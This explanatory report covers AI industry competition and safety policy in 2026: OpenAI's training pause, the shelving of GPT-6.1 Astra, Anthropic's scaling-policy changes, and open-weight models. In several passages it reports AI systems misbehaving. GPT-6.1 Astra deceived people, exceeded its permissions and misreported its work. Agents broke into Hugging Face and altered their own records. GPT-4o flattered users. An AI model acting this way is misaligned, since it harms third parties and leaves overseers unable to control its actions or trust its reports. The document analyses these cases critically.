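OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. At the end of August, some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training or evaluation. After an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

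OpenAI made these changes while its main rival, Anthropic, was not pausing. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that it would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its own report. A company that pauses alone can lose ground to its rivals. But AI companies also compete for researchers, many of whom care about safety, so competition can sometimes reward caution. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, quoted by Axios, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He also expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last.

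OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking ability, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the breach and Astra's abilities as reasons for the new precautions.

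The delay was short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first and that paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities restricted to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI decided by itself when it had done enough testing, and it is hard to tell whether 27 days was enough, since a company can do a lot of testing in that time if it gives testers plenty of computing power and access.

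### Two models held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

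OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence against the simplest version of the race to the bottom. OpenAI ran the tests, got a bad result and gave up a planned product because of it. That same month, it was releasing models at "breakneck speed", according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). GPT-6 Astra had come out at the start of September, and two more GPT-6 models had followed the week before the cancellation.

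Those releases also made the decision easier. OpenAI already had a model to sell that it said was better than Anthropic's best, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). GPT-6.1 would have been a risky product, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI also had reason to avoid another accident, because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face breach and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. The August delay is arguably better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI was then holding back the model it needed to catch up with Anthropic.

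Competition may also help explain why the model behaved badly. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for agents that finish difficult work without help, so every developer has a reason to train its models not to give up. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face also kept going when they should have stopped. Making a model persistent without making it ignore limits is a technical problem, and developers have less time to solve it when rivals keep selling more persistent agents. Competition can therefore make models more dangerous even if it doesn't shorten testing.

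Anthropic also gave up sales when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. The restriction lasted longer than OpenAI's delay, but it was also partly a postponement. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic may also have benefited from the publicity of having made a model too dangerous to sell. The precaution was still useful to the organisations that used Mythos Preview to fix their software.

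Both companies have accepted delays of weeks or months, but it is unknown whether they would accept a delay long enough to lose many of their customers. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving GPT-6.1 probably delayed the company by only about a month. The next company to get such a result may have no other new model to sell. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it.

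### Can early release make later models safer?

Developers often argue that releasing models early and frequently makes AI safer, because real use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and names it as a basis of its safety policy in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). If the argument is right, less testing before each release might be acceptable, since users would find the remaining faults while models were still fairly harmless.

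The argument for learning from release is strong for rare faults. Testers need about 30,000 conversations to have a good chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce that fault about 10,000 times on the first day. Users also do things no tester would think of and react in ways a test can't reproduce.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 shows how this can work. Users quickly noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with almost anything. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained the mistake a few days later in the post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

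The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that specifically measured sycophancy, and it trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions. Spending more time on the same tests would not have helped much. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy, or more willingness to delay the release because of a vague warning.

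The fault came partly from learning from users. OpenAI had added a training signal based on whether people gave the model's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought this signal had weakened another that had been limiting sycophancy. Feedback from real use can therefore mislead developers. The trial also gives reason to doubt that customers will push companies towards safety, since the customers in it preferred the worse model.

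OpenAI learned from the episode. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the metrics are good. Later models could benefit from an earlier model's mistake, which fits the argument for early release. OpenAI may have followed the same approach when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, though the breach at Hugging Face was a more recent reason for caution.

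OpenAI could reverse the update because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version. Users noticed the fault in ordinary conversations and complained publicly. Most of the harm stopped once the update was reversed. Someone who had received too much praise for a business plan could usually still change their mind, though a person in a mental health crisis might have suffered lasting harm. Early release is a much worse way to find faults when these conditions are absent.

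### When learning from use fails

Some harm can't be undone. If each of the 10,000 faulty conversations in the example wastes a few minutes, the developer learns something useful and little harm is done. If one in a thousand leads to a serious injury, ten people are injured on the first day. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, a single case would be too many, even if later models were safer. A fault in published weights can't be undone either, because the developer can't take back the copies, even if the harm has barely begun.

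A developer also can't learn from a fault that nobody reports. The two weaknesses of GPT-6.1 Astra are especially bad together, because if an agent exceeds its permissions and then describes its work inaccurately, the user sees a finished task and a reassuring summary. The agents in the Hugging Face breach altered their own records, and METR and Redwood had to study the transcripts in detail to reconstruct what the agents had done. Wider use would produce more faults of this kind, but not necessarily more complaints. Criminals who get help from a model have no reason to complain either. A developer can partly make up for this by monitoring, but safety then depends on the monitoring rather than on the number of users.

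Finding faults in a model helps a developer little if it doesn't have time to act on them. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so training of the second model must have been far along before many people had used the first. Faults found in the first could still have led to new tests or filters for the second, but probably not to a different approach to training. Competition that shortens the time between releases can therefore weaken the best argument for releasing early, which is that developers learn from the faults users find.

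Finally, customers can't find faults in a model they never use. OpenAI's internal research model broke into Hugging Face's systems without being released to the public. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote after the breach that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a badly behaved model can do damage during training or testing. A company could learn from such an accident, as OpenAI did, but Hugging Face suffered part of the damage without having agreed to take part in the test.

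OpenAI has since started testing models before its own staff use them. It says that GPT-6 Astra and similar models must pass an alignment evaluation first, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Internal use matters for judging whether competition makes companies less careful, because the release date is only the part that outsiders can see. A developer could delay a release by three months, which would keep customers safer during that time, and still keep racing by using the model to build the next one.

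## How do companies' safety policies respond to rivals?

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous AI abilities call for which protections. Some frameworks also set out what the company will do if a rival is less careful. These are unusually direct evidence of how competition affects safety, because the company has written down in advance which precautions depend on what others do. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

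### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined levels of model ability and the protections each required. It committed to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach a level before that level's protections were ready.

Anthropic's safety policy included an exception for rivals' conduct, which the company later widened. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that if it did so, it would also urge the US government to regulate. An open-weight model that passed a threshold would meet this condition almost automatically, because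 its developer can't enforce filters or monitoring.

The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, keep records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding: each developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use the model, or stolen weights, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit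 to meeting the industry recommendations on its own.

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Governments had been slow to act, some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve, and it had proved hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

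Anthropic kept its existing protections, and the biggest change was to its starting point for future ones. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and would lower them only if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Where companies start can affect which protections they end up with, even when they want the same thing. Suppose two companies would each pay for an expensive protection as long as the other had it too. If both already have it, neither has a reason to drop it, but if both start without it, neither has a reason to go first.

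### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. Its Appendix A sets out three scenarios in which rivals' behaviour changes what Anthropic must do. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

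| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
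| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The duty to delay while in the lead may not last long. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to build its safety argument. It would lose its lead before the argument was ready, and could then go ahead without the argument unless all its competitors had strong safety measures.

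Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to delay if rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which may be the most likely situation. It also doesn't require a delay if Anthropic can't tell how careful they are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this leaves the decision to the company at the time.

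If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must publish what it knows about rivals' models and protections, how this affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve. But the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's filing for a share sale.

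### Did the threshold of November 2026 change anything?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen without such help. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold improvement in a year, together they bring a ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the speed-up, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

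It is unclear whether this means Anthropic has a "highly capable" model. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold, though the company wasn't certain. But the scenario in which Anthropic leads also covers a model it is about to develop, so expecting to develop a highly capable model soon might be enough to meet that part of the condition.

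The other part is harder to meet because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra was better than Anthropic's best model, and Anthropic can't see what OpenAI or Google is using internally.

The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures probably doesn't apply either. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, and in September OpenAI shelved a model partly because of deception. Developers of open models make that scenario even less likely. If Moonshot is close to having a highly capable model and plans to publish the weights, it could hardly argue that no state-backed team could misuse the model. The scenario doesn't apply if even one developer is in that position, however careful the others are.

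That leaves general upleveling, which applied before the threshold was met and doesn't require a delay. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications, so it may reach a different conclusion.

The threshold does bring Anthropic's own plans into effect, and the company had already started some of that work. It had launched its security research projects by April. In October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to find such jailbreaks.

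The consequences could have been much greater under the policy in force until February, which had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic would have had to pause if the required protections weren't ready, unless it used the exception for rivals. It dropped its promise to pause less than nine months before it said it had reached a point where the promise might have applied. Competition clearly changed what the policy requires, but Anthropic might not have paused even under the old policy. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely.

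They also see an advantage in the new policy. Under the old one, crossing a threshold could force a pause, which gave Anthropic a strong reason not to admit that it had crossed one. The November statement fits this argument, but a company selling shares also has legal reasons to tell investors about serious risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although the company's August report had put the acceleration at less than double. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's unredacted figures, Zinner says, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by then. When the result is this close, a company can easily choose the answer that suits it, even if crossing the threshold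 would no longer force a pause.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai

Under a clause added to its safety framework in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025).

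These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old exception, and the public acknowledgement would make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly. But OpenAI would still decide whether it had met the conditions. If a rival's safeguards were very weak, OpenAI could also weaken its own a great deal and still be the more careful company. The main limit would then be the condition about overall risk. Because that condition concerns marginal risk, small increases could still add up.

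OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI reached this conclusion even though the release of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro arguably already allowed it to use the clause. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was already rewriting that framework, so the clause may change.

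Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations for the industry a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said these protections would do much less good if only some developers used them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not set out conditions as specific as OpenAI's.

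Z.ai's framework, by contrast, sets fixed limits that the company may not exceed even if a rival is careless. This is a stronger written commitment, but it depends on how Z.ai judges its own models, and the company published GLM-5.3 after warning of the model's hacking skills.

### Does pausing alone put the least careful developers in front?

Anthropic argues against pausing alone because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic makes money by not pausing, so the argument deserves scrutiny. It holds only if the company would lose its place at the frontier by pausing, rivals wouldn't slow down too, and having a careful company at the frontier makes AI safer overall.

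A short pause doesn't seem to make a company fall behind its rivals. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August 2026 while Anthropic carried on, and still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. But Anthropic was worried about protections that might take years to develop. Money probably wouldn't be the immediate problem. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, but also that it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. He interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, which a pause at this threshold would restrict.

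Economic models differ on whether rivals would slow down or speed up in response to a credible safety commitment. A commitment with an exception for when rivals are careless is less credible than one without, so it probably affects rivals less in either case.

The benefit of having a careful company at the frontier is uncertain. Its safety research may help everyone, but its new models pressure rivals to release better ones. To justify working at the frontier, Anthropic would have to show that its research does more good than this pressure does harm.

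A pause might also help by showing that the danger is serious. A company that gives up revenue is more convincing than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on selling, and Williams and Freund think a pause could have prompted governments or other companies to act. A pause is less likely to have that effect when the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic's results in biology, because outsiders might conclude that the company was overreacting or had technical problems. A pause would be most convincing from a company that was clearly ahead, and Appendix A requires delay in that case.

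Making a pledge depend on rivals also gives a company an excuse not to wait. The company judges its rivals from outside, with incomplete information and a financial interest in finding them careless. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company has to match its rivals only when there is strong evidence that they are careful, so it has little obligation to wait if it knows little about them. Rivals could reduce this problem by publishing better evidence about their protections, but each has its own reasons for secrecy.

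Other companies may also follow Anthropic in weakening their safety policies. Many based their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will weaken their promises without adding the public reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange. The order of events fits this concern, since Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, before Google DeepMind made its measures conditional in February 2025 and OpenAI added its clause that April. But the three companies may instead have responded to the same pressure, and Anthropic was the last of them to recast its strictest protections as recommendations or optional measures.

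The argument against pausing alone is strongest against an open-ended promise to stop until a company has protections it may be unable to build, and much weaker against smaller promises. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or require board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. A company could also promise a pause of fixed length, such as two months, which would limit what it could lose. For longer delays, Anthropic and OpenAI now want governments to help slow the whole industry (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*; OpenAI, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

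### Can companies push each other to improve?

Anthropic hoped that its safety policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better protections. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies later added filters like its own against biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but its policy did come first. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks, so a voluntary practice can spread through law to companies that would not have copied it.

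In a more recent case, Anthropic had said by late October 2026 that it would bring in outside evaluators to work inside the company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promised them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a first phase with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI may have been matching Anthropic, but after the Hugging Face breach it had good reasons of its own to invite outsiders in.

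The general upleveling scenario could encourage more of this, and it applies even to burdensome protections, as long as the burden on Anthropic would be about the same as on the competitor. For example, Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that monitoring were significantly better than Anthropic's and would add a similar overhead for Anthropic, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it. It could keep training new models in the meantime, so a company could spend a long time catching up while its models became more dangerous.

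Companies can match only the rival safety measures they can see. They can read each other's frameworks and test each other's public filters, but they know much less about how rivals protect weights or supervise models used internally. Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports, and Williams and Freund point out that the company largely grades its own progress. A race to the top may therefore improve visible protections most, and do less for the hidden ones needed while the next dangerous model is still inside the company.

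Developers of open models can match a rival's testing before release and its filtering of training data, but not its monitoring or account bans.

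## How do open release and competition drive each other?

A developer that publishes the weights of an expensive model gives a copy to its rivals as well as its customers. Companies do this because they expect to gain something else, often in a way that hurts a competitor. Competitors then have to respond, sometimes by publishing a model of their own.

### Why give away an expensive model?

A new company can use open weights to get noticed. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, says that a widely downloaded model helps a newcomer attract staff, investors and customers. For example, MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

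An established company may want others to build on its technology. If many programmers use the same model, its developer can more easily add their improvements to its own products (*Openness in AI and downstream governance*, 2025). By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to a Hugging Face count cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba also charges for running Qwen on its cloud service, so the free model can bring in paying customers. Nvidia's interest in open models is partly defensive. OpenAI and Anthropic buy a lot of Nvidia's chips but are trying to depend on them less, and *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that users of open models could eventually replace the two companies as Nvidia's main customers.

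A company that is behind can also use open weights to force down the leader's prices. It gives up little revenue, because few customers would pay top prices for the second-best model. According to Luong, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored the same on one index of ability.

Chinese developers have government support as well. Luong explains that China started late and has limited access to the best chips, so its government promotes open models to spread AI through the economy without depending on foreign technology. Some provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees described open release as a strategy to make other countries dependent on China. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee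 (2026), quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who said the approach combines cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

Luong is more cautious and leaves open whether China releases models openly by preference or out of necessity. A shortage of chips could explain much of this openness, because a company that can't serve the whole world from its own servers can still reach users everywhere if they run the model on theirs.

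### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, suggested that a Chinese company could get close to the best American models despite US limits on chip exports. Other Chinese developers followed with open models, and in August 2025 Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models that same month. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI wanted to win back some of these users. OpenAI kept its best models closed, so it could compete with Qwen and DeepSeek without giving away the products that earned it the most.

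Kimi K3 had a more sudden effect. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, promising performance close to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at a fraction of the cost (Fortune, 2026). Shares in rival AI companies plunged, according to *China's Moonshot AI launched its largest model ever* (Tolomia, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public, so no share price directly showed how much investors thought K3 would cost them. An analyst quoted in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) thought K3 changed little because the equipment to run it well costs $4 million to $6 million per rack. But customers can use K3 without buying the equipment, and the companies that host it can compete with each other on price.

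*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examined 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Investors may therefore expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. But the sample is small, other news may have moved the market on the same days, and the results for technology shares were too noisy to support a conclusion. A study cited by Björkegren provides more direct evidence that open and closed models compete. It found that their market shares in one marketplace shifted with their relative prices and abilities.

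### American companies on Chinese models

The House committees obtained documents from three American companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each of which cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Until then, a customer who heard about a flaw in Kimi would not have known that it might also affect Composer 2.

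Use of Chinese models goes well beyond these companies. Hall cites Mozilla's finding that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch models to save money, so Chinese models likely have a smaller share of AI use overall.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, though the developers may hope to charge later. The House Homeland Security Committee says that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The two chairs compare the danger to that of Huawei's network equipment, which cost the US government billions of dollars to replace. DoorDash's answers suggest that dependence on AI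 models is less severe. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A company can also keep running the copy it has if the terms for newer models get worse.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because the follower's model can learn the steps as well as the result. DeepSeek, for example, used reasoning from its own R1 model to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama.

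Distillation costs much less than the work it copies. If the leader charges $20 per million tokens, a follower can collect a million answers of 5,000 tokens each for $100,000. The follower still needs a good model to start with and the computing power to train it, but it avoids much of the trial and error that went into teaching the leader's model to solve the problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but can't help them catch up fully or move ahead. He also says it partly defeats limits on chip exports because it requires less computing power. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it loses sales to models that it accuses others of copying from its own.

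In the disputed cases, companies broke the leader's rules to get its outputs. According to the House Select Committee on China, an April 2026 White House memo warned that foreign groups, mostly in China, were using proxy accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale. The November report says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks that hid their identity.

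Records of accounts and requests can be good evidence that someone collected answers on a large scale, but they don't show how much those answers improved a particular model. The evidence about individual models is weaker. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Axios presented this as unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. The Decoder's suggestion that Kimi K3 learned from Claude is also unproven. A model can also pick up another's habits from AI-written text on the internet, so a resemblance between two models doesn't prove that one developer broke the other's rules.

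Open weights make copying even easier, because a follower can start from the weights themselves. Chinese developers refine each other's published models this way, and Luong credits the practice with rapid improvements at low cost. A closed developer can slow distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding its model's reasoning or keeping its best model for internal use. Keeping the model internal is the most effective of these, but it also keeps the model away from outside testers, so fear of copying could make the most capable models harder to scrutinise.

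### Do open models speed up the race or weaken it?

Some people fear that cheap open models push leading developers to release faster and spend less on safety. Others hope that these models weaken the race by making it less profitable to be first. Both can happen at once, because the first effect is on when developers release a model and the second is on whether they build it.

Open models could weaken the race to build better models by shortening the time a developer profits from its lead. Suppose a new closed model costs $3 billion to build and earns its developer an extra $500 million a month until an open model matches it. A twelve-month lead would bring in $6 billion and a four-month lead $2 billion, so the developer would build the model if it expected the longer lead but not if it expected the shorter one.

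Once the leader has built the model, it has to decide how long to test it. If an open rival will publish an equally good model on a fixed date, each extra month of testing costs the leader $500 million. But if the rival catches up by distillation, which requires the leader's outputs, its four months begin only when the leader releases the model. Another month of testing then delays both companies, and the leader still earns its $2 billion, but a month later. If money loses 1% of its value for each month of delay, this costs the leader about $20 million. Rivals that rely on distillation therefore put much less pressure on the leader to shorten testing than rivals that make the same advances independently. Other closed developers may also release first, in which case waiting is expensive however the open rival catches up.

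AI spending gives little evidence that open models have weakened the race. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would invest more than $400 billion in 2026, up from at least $350 billion in 2025, the year DeepSeek released R1. If R1 had made being first much less valuable, at least some of these companies would probably have cut back. Still, spending might have grown even faster without open models, and some of the new data centres will run them.

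The reward for leading in AI may also depend less on sales than it once did. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research keeps that advantage even if a free model takes some of its customers. A government that wants military superiority has little reason to care how much AI companies can charge.

The evidence that open models reduce safety work is also thin. OpenAI's testers complained of shorter deadlines three months after R1 came out, but press accounts linked the hurry to Meta, Google and xAI, of which only Meta mainly published open models. In the two months after K3's weights came out, OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled another because of safety concerns. A strong open competitor therefore doesn't always prevent caution, but it probably shortens each lead a closed developer gains, which gives that developer a reason to have its next model ready sooner.

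### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 also started a political dispute. Soon after its launch, parts of the Trump administration were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said these models should meet the same standards as American ones, though the US had no detailed standards yet. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said these warnings could lead to regulatory capture, where rules meant to improve safety protect the largest companies from competition.

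Two days later, technology companies published a letter defending open weights. PPC Land counted 77 signatories at first, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 by early August. They included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), says that open models lower costs and free customers from depending on one provider. It admits that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". It also defends distillation as a common technique and asks governments to address unlawful copying through narrower measures.

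Google and OpenAI initially stayed out but signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and Sacks and others accused it of using safety to defend its business.

Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition but said this had never been his goal. He wanted tighter limits on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

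Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if all went well. The letter's best evidence comes from computer security, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it, but that advantage may not carry over to biology.

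Sacks did not accept Amodei's answer and repeated in August that Anthropic was using fear to win strict rules that only it could easily follow, according to Fortune (2026). The charge is partly fair, because Anthropic's proposals on chips and distillation would slow its cheapest competitors even without a ban. But Anthropic does not seem to be trying to burden every small rival. Compulsory tests would apply to its own models too, and Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models built by startups and universities.

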